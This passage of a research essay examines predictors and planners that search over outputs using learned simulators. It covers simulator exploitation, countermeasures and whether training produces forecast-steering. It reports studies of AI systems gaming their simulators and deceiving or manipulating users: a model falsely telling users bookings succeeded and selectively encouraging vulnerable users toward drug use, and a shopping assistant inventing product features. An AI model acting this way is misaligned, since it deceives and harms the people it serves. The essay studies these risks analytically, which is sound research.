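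The number of candidates can overstate the problem when the candidates are similar. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that similar candidates have similar errors, so a search over k of them makes fewer than k independent comparisons. For example, a simulator that misjudges the response to a forecast of "61%" will probably misjudge the response to "62%" in the same way. Written messages differ much more than these two forecasts do. Even with similar candidates, choosing the best can still inflate its apparent improvement substantially. In one of the paper's tests, a program made 20 evaluations on the same 50 maths problems, and the best would typically have appeared 6.2 percentage points better even if no candidate was a real improvement.

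The curse can lead a predictor to publish a false forecast even when nobody responds to its announcements. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, whatever the predictor announces. The simulator gets this right for every candidate announcement except 70%, which it wrongly predicts would raise the chance to 70%. Under the quadratic score, the honest announcement of 60% earns 0.52 in simulation and the announcement of 70% earns 0.58, so the predictor publishes 70%. The event still happens 60% of the time, and the real average score is 0.50.

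If the simulated probability is off by e, the estimated quadratic score for announcing a probability p is off by (4p − 2)e. This error is zero when p is 50% and reaches 2e in size when p is 0% or 100%. The search is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes about how people respond to confident announcements.

### A controller that beat its simulator and lost the game

The standard example of *model exploitation*, in which a search or learning system takes advantage of its simulator's mistakes, comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and 750 counts as solving the level.

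They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. From these they trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller, with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the game simulated by these networks. Unlike the robot's loop, which searches over movements during use, this method searches over controllers during training, but both select for success in the simulation.

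In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick existed in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that they had given the controller access to the simulator's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

To fix this, the researchers made the simulator more random. The simulator predicts probabilities for the next frame and draws from them, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller over 100 real games.

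| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Cheating explains only part of this. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the monsters fire again and the tricks less reliable, but at 1.30 the simulated game became too hard to learn from. The simulated score was highest at 0.10, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find out that 1.15 worked best.

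### When more search helps

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, made search inside a learned model work very well (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Without being told the rules of Go, chess, shogi or the Atari games, it learned a model that predicts only the reward, the likely winner or future score, and promising next moves. It uses the model to explore a tree of possible continuations, then plays a move that the search has examined often.

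In training, MuZero searched for about a tenth of a second per move in Go. When the researchers then let it search for up to ten seconds, its play kept improving and matched that of a program that searched with the true rules. In Atari games, however, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

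MuZero also learned from what happened when it acted on its searches. If the search overrated a move, MuZero played it, did worse than predicted and trained on the result. The Doom controller got no such feedback, because its simulator had learned only from random play. A predictor that used search and published often would get feedback too, but only about the announcements it published, and its mistakes would harm readers.

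### Simulators in 2025 and 2026

Later simulators cover far richer worlds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings without playing it during training. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recordings and imitate the players, then practised inside its own world model. In 1,000 real games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation system that started from a large vision-language model. It also found diamonds in 0.7% of games, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

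Hafner and colleagues took two precautions relevant to exploitation. During practice, they penalised Dreamer 4 for moving away from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. They also trained the world model on an unselected sample of the recordings, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A model trained mostly on successful attempts might predict that attempts usually succeed. A simulator of newspaper readers would have a similar fault if its developers trained it mainly on forecasts that had turned out well.

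Websites are closer to the forecaster's situation, because a user can't always undo an action such as placing an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model as its simulator. The agent lists some possible clicks or text entries, and the language model describes in words how the page would change after each. A separately prompted model then scores whether the simulated result completes the task (1 point), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0). The agent averages several scores for each action and takes the one with the highest average.

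WebDreamer, using the 2024 model GPT-4o as its simulator, completed 23.6% of the tasks in a set of test websites. An agent that chose actions without looking ahead completed 17.6%, and one that explored by actually clicking and backtracking completed 26.2%. Simulation also raised success from 26% to 37% on one set of live-website tasks and from 20.2% to 25% on another. Most of the gain disappeared when the scoring model ranked actions without simulating them.

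WebDreamer's performance depended on the quality of its simulator. With a small general-purpose model as the simulator, it did slightly worse than the agent without lookahead on two of the three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million web interactions, a model of the same size came close to GPT-4o. Looking further ahead didn't help. With two or three simulated steps, the language model proposed convenient actions that the predicted page didn't offer, and every option looked fairly good.

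Developers have since built larger simulators of this kind. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes WebWorld as the first world model of the open web trained at scale, and says it improves both the training of agents and their search during use. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) mentions another, R-WoM, which looks up information to reduce invented or outdated predictions.

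A bigger model doesn't always help a planner reach more distant targets. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested robot planners that simulate five steps at a time. The planners chose actions reliably only when the target was five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range. Even when a planner used the real simulator, its success rate fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Some failures therefore come from judging a plan before its results appear, and a perfect model would not prevent them.

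### Plans that work only in the simulator

The clearest recent measurements of exploitation come from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026). An adversarial example is an image that researchers have adjusted until a classifier wrongly labels it, with high confidence, as a cat, for example. A planner adjusts actions until a world model predicts success, so it might fool the model in the same way. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't.

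Most tests of planners record only whether the robot succeeds in the end. Tian and colleagues instead stopped the search after every round and carried out the current plan. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner drew 300 action sequences and used the best 30 to guide the next round. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted distance from the goal kept falling throughout. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

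Much of the trouble came from a fault in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, and underestimated by half how far an action changed the position. The search exploited this error by finding plans with oversized actions. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%. The usual check on a model's predictions, which the faulty model had passed, doesn't concentrate on the cases that a search seeks out.

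Tian and colleagues also measured how the search came to depend on the model's errors. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

Not every planner had this problem. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planning method, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. This variation helps to explain an apparent disagreement with *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which found that the cross-entropy method hardly exploited its model at all in a maze task. Tian and colleagues also tried the method in a maze, with the same type of world model, and it lost no solved problems there, so its apparent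 robustness depends on the task.

Agrawal and colleagues found that planners that use gradients severely exploited the model's errors. Such a planner calculates which small change to each action would most improve the predicted result, makes that change, and repeats. In the maze, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the true distance did not. The researchers carried out the faulty plans, recorded what really happened and retrained the model on the results. This raised success in the maze from 68% to 88%, but had no effect on the other two tasks where they tried it. Training the model on small disturbances chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible raised success in the maze to 98%. The method in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks the gradients that pass through the simulated states, so that the planner can't use them to find the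 model's weak points.

A planner can't easily tell when its plan exploits errors in the model. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish failing plans from successful ones by their predicted cost, how unusual their predicted states were and how extreme their actions were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no method scored above 0.63. The forecaster that announced 70% would have the same difficulty, because the event happened 70% of the time in its simulation, which made the announcement look perfectly accurate.

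### Which countermeasures would work for announcements?

Engineers' countermeasures aim to make the simulated score match the real one. That would help the forecaster that announced 70% because its simulator was wrong. It wouldn't stop the forecaster in the previous section, which announced 67.5% because readers really would respond and the score would rise. For announcements, each countermeasure could therefore reduce mistakes while making this kind of steering more reliable.

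#### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately. Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a cautious planner gives lower scores to plans that cause disagreement. On Wall, this raised the success rate from 39% to 61%. Many attempts still failed, perhaps because the models had learned from the same faulty positions and made the same mistake.

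A searching predictor could do the same by giving each announcement the lowest score that any of its simulators predicts. Suppose a second simulator correctly predicts a 60% chance of the event whatever the announcement. The worst score for announcing 70% is 0.50 and the worst for announcing 60% is 0.52, so the predictor announces 60%, the honest forecast. But if the simulators disagree about everything, the safest announcement is 50%, which scores exactly 0.50 whether or not the event happens, so extreme pessimism would make the forecaster useless.

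The type of uncertainty being penalised also matters. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an older method, MOPO, that penalises simulated rewards according to how random the outcome seems. That may be sensible for a robot, but it would be harmful for a forecaster because it would add to the existing incentive to make events more predictable. Penalising disagreement between simulators doesn't have this effect, since several simulators can agree that an event has a 50% chance of happening.

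#### Staying near the data

The robot arm's limit of 13 centimetres keeps its movements close to those in the training videos, and Dreamer 4's penalty keeps it close to human play. Such limits don't rule out every bad plan. When Tian and colleagues restricted actions on Wall to the range in the training data, the planner still lost 37% of the problems it had solved. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the restriction didn't reduce the losses, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

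This countermeasure also limits steering through announcements. A developer could penalise the predictor for moving away from what an ordinary forecaster would say. For the forecaster that announced 67.5% instead of an honest 60%, a penalty of 0.8x², where x is the exaggeration, halves the exaggeration and brings the report down to 63.75%. A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration further, but never to zero, because a small enough exaggeration still gains the forecaster more than the penalty takes away. A strict limit, such as two percentage points either way, would cap the exaggeration in a numerical forecast. Such a limit is harder to define for written messages, because a few words can change how people respond.

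#### Short rollouts

Errors build up when a simulation uses its own predictions as inputs, so many planners simulate only a few steps. MOPO typically uses one to five, and WebDreamer worked best with one. A planner can often judge a plan by the progress it makes towards the goal in a short simulation, but a forecaster can't score an announcement until the event has happened or failed to happen. Simulating only the first day doesn't show whether a bank will fail within a month. The developer could simulate the first day's withdrawals and estimate the rest from past bank failures, but that would bring back some of the error the simulation was supposed to remove. Short simulations are more practical for questions that resolve quickly.

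#### Checking against reality

Some systems test their best candidates before relying on them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of proposed experiments. The system then runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the real results to the records the model uses to make predictions. A forecaster could similarly show its leading announcements to a small group of readers and compare their reactions with the simulated ones. This would reveal many mistakes about individual readers, but it would be less informative about a bank run, in which each depositor also responds to the others.

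Developers could also compare the score a searching predictor expected with the score it received. If the expected score is consistently higher, the search is probably exploiting its simulator, although the optimizer's curse alone would produce some gap. This check can't rule out steering, because a predictor that steers people with an accurate simulator would show no gap.

Tian and colleagues found a test that doesn't require acting in the real world. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from two successive states. The planner runs this network on its predicted states and penalises a plan if the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added only 0.2% to the planning time.

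A similar test for announcements would use the simulated readers' behaviour to infer which forecast they had read. If the candidate forecast is 30% but the simulated depositors behave like people who have read 80%, the simulation is suspect. The test relies on behaviour that reveals the forecast, so it would work best for influential announcements and would not work for forecasts that people ignore. It would also pass an announcement that steers people exactly as the simulation predicts.

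## Do current systems choose words by simulating their readers?

Some research systems choose their words by simulating the reader. They write several replies, have a language model play the reader, and send the reply that gets the best simulated reaction. Other developers run such simulations only in training, and the finished system answers directly. In both cases, the designers mostly reward the system for persuading, helping or pleasing the user, so these systems resemble a searching predictor more in how they work than in what they aim for.

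### Simulating the user before each reply

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents GDP-Zero, a chatbot that tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Before each message, GDP-Zero runs a search in which a single language model, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, proposes strategies, writes the chatbot's messages, plays the user and estimates how well the conversation is going.

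```
repeat up to 50 times:
    pick a strategy, favouring those that have done well so far
    write a message that uses it, and the user's simulated answer
    ask the simulated user, "Would you like to make a donation?"
    record how willing the user seems
take the strategy that the search tried most often
send the best message written for it
```

The search can follow a strategy through several turns. One odd answer from the simulated user could distort every later step, so GDP-Zero keeps up to three versions of each exchange.

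Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare GDP-Zero's messages with those that ChatGPT wrote without planning. ChatGPT preferred GDP-Zero's message 51% of the time with five simulations per message, which took 18 seconds, and 59% of the time with 50 simulations, which took over 12 minutes. The researchers also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots. The 40 who talked to GDP-Zero put their chance of donating at 79% on average, compared with 73% for the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be chance. The GDP-Zero group agreed more strongly that the chatbot had increased their intention to donate (4.30 against 3.77 on a five-point scale) and found it less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The search may have found better arguments, or it may have found forms of pressure that people didn't notice, and ratings from the people being persuaded don't show which.

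A later planner simulates whole conversations to the end, makes the strategies in the best one more likely, and repeats. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the same donation task. The judge preferred its messages to unplanned ones 69% of the time after a search of about four minutes, and 77% after a deeper search of about 17 minutes. Human raters also preferred the deeper search overall. Unlike some of the robot planners, this one had not reached the point where more search made its choices worse.

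The planner also succeeded in every test conversation in emotional support, tutoring and bargaining. These results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated test users ran on the same language models as those in the planner's search. A message that exploited a quirk of the planner's simulated user would probably have worked on the test user too.

The bargaining results show how a deeper search can do worse on an outcome its score doesn't measure. The planner played a buyer, and its reward, as described, was 1 for a successful conversation minus 0.001 for each turn, with nothing for price. With ChatGPT as the underlying model, the shallower search got the buyer 64% of the way from the seller's target price to the buyer's own. The deeper search reached a deal sooner but got only 52% of the way. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the deeper search got a slightly better price.

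The planner whose goal comes closest to accuracy tries to work out which product a shopper wants. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, gave it 300 candidate products and at most five turns. Each turn, it either asks a question or recommends a product. If all the products are equally likely, a question whose answers split them into four equal groups leaves 75. The planner simulates possible answers several turns ahead, and its score for a conversation is

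score = 1 if the shopper accepts the product − 0.5 if the shopper rejects it − 0.1 per turn + 0.2 × expected reduction in uncertainty

The last term rewards the planner for becoming more certain about the shopper, much as an accuracy score rewards a forecaster when the outcome becomes more certain. But this planner can't gain by changing what the shopper wants, because its simulator looks up each answer in a table of product features and keeps the desired product the same. A search can only exploit effects that its simulator includes. If the simulated shoppers could change their minds, the planner might do well by talking them into a popular product that is easy to guess. When Ling and colleagues tested the planner on a separate simulated shopper, played by a language model, the planner found the right product more often and in fewer turns than earlier methods.

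None of these planners is scored on forecast accuracy, but a developer could add such a score without changing the search. GDP-Zero could announce the chance of a donation with each message and be scored on how accurate the announcement is. Suppose a polite appeal leads 73% of users to donate and a rude one leads 5%. If both announcements are honest, the polite appeal earns 0.61 on average under the quadratic score and the rude one earns 0.91. The original GDP-Zero would send the polite appeal, but the version scored on accuracy would send the rude one, because it is easier to predict that users will refuse.

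### Simulating users only in training

A user won't usually wait 12 minutes for a reply. Developers can avoid the delay by running the simulations in training and rewarding the model for replies that turn out well.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this method to train a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to work with people on documents, code and mathematics. After each candidate reply, a second model played the user and the conversation continued for a few turns. The reward for the reply was the average, over these simulated futures, of

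task success − a penalty for length + engagement

A language model rated how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1. The length penalty was at most 1, so that it wouldn't outweigh everything else. Simulating two turns ahead balanced performance well against the computation required.

In tests with simulated users, the share of maths problems solved rose from 11% to 16.5%, and the judged interactivity of document-writing sessions doubled from 0.46 to 0.92. The documents improved less, from 32.2 to 36.8 on a measure of similarity to the target article. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM, which was trained entirely on simulated reactions, than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time.

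It had also learned a general habit of asking for clarification. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, trained a chatbot for motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps people change their habits. GPT-3.5 played patients who smoked or were obese, and a separate copy filled in questionnaires about each session. For each turn, the chatbot wrote several replies, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one with the highest questionnaire score over the one with the lowest. When each reply was scored immediately, the average score rose from 3.45 to 3.78 after four rounds of training, then fell to 3.57 after seven. Simulating five further steps before scoring each reply gave higher and steadier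 results. The questionnaires covered satisfaction with the session and the relationship with the therapist, so a chatbot could score well without helping anyone to stop smoking.

Simulated users can also teach a model about people without rewarding or selecting its replies for the reactions they cause. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose beliefs, goals and moods changed during a conversation. A teacher model that could read this hidden state wrote replies to suit it. The researchers then trained other models to imitate these replies while seeing only the conversation, so the models had to learn to infer what the user was thinking. The trained models did 27 to 41 percentage points better at following users' preferences, and two of the three also got better at reasoning about what people believe and will do. This training gives a model some of the knowledge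 of readers that a searching predictor's simulator would need.

### When the user's approval is the reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that rewarding a model for users' reactions can produce manipulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a language model that its developer had trained to behave safely, had it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly trained it on replies that received especially positive or negative feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

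In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and received an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

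In another setting, which is closer to steering by a forecaster, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead, so it increased its reward by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that all users enjoy the harmful choice.

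They used a different setting, in which users sought therapy, to test what happens when few people are vulnerable. Only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. After training, it scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

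Training had made the replies that users rewarded more likely, and the model wrote one reply at a time without simulating its users. The manipulation didn't depend on long-term planning either, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers trained over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. A ban on run-time search would therefore not have prevented the manipulation.

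In 2022, Micah Carroll and others worked on predicting how a recommender system would shift its users' preferences. Williams and colleagues, who include Carroll, cite that work as evidence that training recommender systems on user feedback can also reward harmful influence.

### What changes when people see the consequences?

Williams and colleagues had no real users, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar problem with real people. They trained shopping assistants that had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. An assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to claim that products had a feature the customer needed, such as 8K resolution on a television, when they didn't. The false claim made the customer expect a good purchase and therefore give a good rating.

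Liang and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated hindsight. A language model played the customer and chose a product, and a simulation then showed whether the product met the customer's needs. The customer rated the assistant only after seeing this outcome. The outcome depended on what the customer bought but not on what the assistant had claimed about it, so a false claim no longer improved the rating.

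The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. They measured true utility as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
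| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. On average, those who used the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

Simulated hindsight doesn't remove the reward for influence. The second assistant still earns more when it changes a customer's decision, but only if the customer is pleased with the result. Hindsight wouldn't help in the same way with a searching predictor, because an accuracy score is already calculated after the outcome and doesn't measure regret.

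### How strongly do published outputs move people?

The reward for steering depends on how strongly people respond, as measured by the slope of the outcome map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a broader measure called *performative power*, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a company could cause by switching between its available actions, such as the traffic predictions a navigation service could publish.

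Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their everyday search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks when moved down one place and more than half when moved down two. With advertisements or shopping boxes added as well, the loss was 66%. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, though there were fewer Bing searches in the data.

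A search engine that ranks pages by how likely people are to click on them partly confirms its own predictions, because people click more on pages that are ranked higher. A page that would get 100 clicks in first place gets 58 in second, so the engine's records make it look less relevant than it is. These figures can't be put directly into the formulas for a forecaster, because a rank isn't a probability.

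A forecaster's incentive to steer depends on the absolute change in probability, which can be small even when the relative change is large. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its click rate by 21%. That was an increase of 0.48 percentage points, or about one extra click for every 200 times the advertisement appeared.

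In medicine, a prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes an example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely (a positive slope). If a model predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital soon after discharge, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the return (a negative slope).

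With a negative slope, a searching predictor would help patients at low risk and slightly harm those who most need care. Suppose each extra percentage point of announced risk leads to enough extra care to reduce the true risk of readmission by 0.3 points. For a patient whose honest forecast is 20%, the best announcement under the quadratic score is 25.6%. The patient gets more care, and the true risk falls to 18.3%. For a patient whose honest forecast is 60%, the best announcement is 58.1%. This patient gets less care, and the true risk rises to 60.6%. The lower announcement improves the predictor's expected score because a likely readmission becomes easier to predict as its probability rises.

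Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* why hospitals and banks can't easily learn such slopes from their ordinary records. Suppose a bank predicts each applicant's risk of default from income alone and charges riskier applicants more interest. Everyone with the same income gets the same prediction, so if poorer applicants default more often, the records don't show how much of the difference comes from their low income and how much from the higher interest that the prediction caused.

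The bank can separate the two if its predictions include some randomness, so that people with the same income sometimes get different predictions. It may also be able to separate them if it sorts applicants into a few risk bands, since the prediction then jumps at each boundary while income changes smoothly, or if the prediction varies with income in a much more complicated way than default does. All three methods require the bank to have kept its past predictions alongside the outcomes. A searching predictor trained on records without past predictions would have to infer its readers' responses from other evidence, such as what people have written about how they react to forecasts.

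## Does ordinary training produce such a search?

A system can know how its readers will respond without using that knowledge to choose its announcements. Developers usually train a forecaster by comparing each forecast with the recorded outcome and adjusting the forecaster to bring its forecasts closer to what happened. This rewards accuracy, but not influencing the outcome through the forecast. Training by trial and error rewards both, because it keeps whatever scored best, regardless of why. Developers often use both methods on the same system.

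### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the score, then move every number slightly in the direction that improves it. When a forecaster announces p for a yes-or-no event, a small change in p affects the expected score S(p, f(p)) in two ways:

slope of the expected score = G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p)

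The first term rewards moving the announcement p towards the event's actual probability, f(p), and the second rewards changing that probability. The second term equals the forecaster's score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't, multiplied by the strength of the readers' response, f′(p). Under the quadratic score, the two terms are 4(f(p) − p) and (4p − 2)f′(p).

The earlier forecaster's honest announcement is 60%, and its readers respond with a slope of 0.3. At 60%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.12, so the full gradient pushes the announcement up. It stops rising at 67.5%, where the terms are −0.21 and +0.21 and cancel.

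Ordinary training never calculates the second term. The forecaster announces p, the event happens or doesn't, and the developer records y = 1 or y = 0. The gradient of the quadratic score is then 4(y − p), with the recorded y treated as a constant. At an announcement of 60%, the gradient is +1.6 when the event happens and −2.4 when it doesn't. Since the event happens 60% of the time, the gradient averages zero, and training on average leaves the honest announcement unchanged.

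A *stop-gradient* calculation treats a varying quantity as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training with such a calculation can settle only on a stable report. It can therefore settle on an honest announcement but not on a profitable exaggeration.

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, produces the stop-gradient by default, because it works backwards through the operations of a program and the readers aren't part of the program. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). Nudging each adjustable number in the network and measuring how the real score changed would include every effect on the world, but a network with a million such numbers would need 1,000,001 runs for a single gradient.

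When a language model learns from old text, its guesses can't change that text. During training, GPT-3 guessed words that people had mostly written years before. Byrnes calls this "postdiction", because the answer is already fixed when the model guesses.

Other training methods restore the missing term. With policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, the system varies its outputs at random and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With Q-learning, it estimates each announcement's average score and picks the announcement with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson explain that both methods lead towards announcements that maximise the score. Neither method needs a world model, because the system searches by publishing announcements and observing the results.

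Trial and error is slow to find small gains, however. In the example above, announcing 60% scores 0.520 on average and announcing 65% scores 0.524. Individual scores vary so much by chance that the forecaster would need about 31,000 trials of each announcement before the difference reached twice its standard error. With a slope of 0.6, announcing 100% scores 0.68 instead of 0.52, and the forecaster would need only about 90 trials of each. A forecaster trained this way could therefore learn drastic steering long before subtle exaggeration, if it ever tried drastic announcements.

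### The starting point picks the prophecy

In the bank-run example, two newspapers that refit their forecasts after each round can start 15 points apart and end up with opposite announcements.

| Rounds of refitting | Start at 50% | Start at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 32% | 72% |
| 10 | 12% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

The first newspaper settles at 10% and the second approaches 90%. Both forecasts are honest and earn the same quadratic score, but neither newspaper has compared the two futures. A searching predictor would announce that a run is certain, whatever forecast it started from.

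The slope of f shows which fixed points attract the forecast. Near 10% the slope is 0.4, so an error of one percentage point shrinks to 0.4 points in the next round. Near 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink more slowly. At 60%, which is also a fixed point, the slope is 1.225, so even the slightest error grows and moves the forecast away.

Gradient descent takes smaller steps than complete refitting, which helps when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose the fixed point is 50% and each extra point in the announcement lowers the true probability by 1.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 55% and refits completely announces 44%, then 57.2%, then 41.4%, moving further from 50% each time. A forecaster who moves only halfway each time goes from 55% to 49.5% and then to 50.05%. Starting near a fixed point, complete refitting converges to it if the slope there (the change in true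 probability per point of announcement) is between −1 and 1. Sufficiently small gradient steps converge if the slope is below 1.

Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, together with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, proved in 2020 when retraining must converge for models with any number of parameters. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit.
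- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss, the penalty that training minimises.
- β, the smoothness, is the fastest that the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. For a single yes-or-no announcement under the quadratic score, β and γ are both 4, so the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. In the bank example, the slope reaches about 1.25, so the theorem doesn't apply and the result can depend on the starting point.

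Kehrenberg and colleagues stress in their survey that all three conditions are necessary for the guarantee. Without them, retraining can fail. For example, if the regulator rescues the bank at any forecast of 50% or more, retraining makes the newspaper alternate forever between announcing 20% and 80%, because each announcement makes the other one accurate.

Jumps like this are common, because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff get extra help. Graduation rates are much higher just below the cutoff than just above it. Even without jumps, finding a single stable model can be very hard. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof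 by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is clearly above 1, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of fixed-point problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster randomise among its past models, as in Perdomo's earlier method. Their learners have low *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. If regret after T rounds grows more slowly than T, the mixture of the T models approaches stability, with an error of at most the regret divided by T. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond. For ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss, the error shrinks as 1/√T.

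Comparing the models "on the same data" has the same effect as a stop-gradient, because it ignores what data the other model would have produced. Treutlein and Hudson point to another definition in the literature, which judges each rival on the outcomes that its own predictions would have caused. Under that definition, only learners that converge to score-maximising reports have low regret. We therefore can't tell whether an algorithm steers from the label "no-regret" alone.

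In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like the newspaper with the regulator. One who retrains on the whole history publishes the average of all past outcomes, which approaches one half. That is the best forecast under squared error here, and the forecaster approaches it without searching for it.

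### Would a trained predictor recognise itself?

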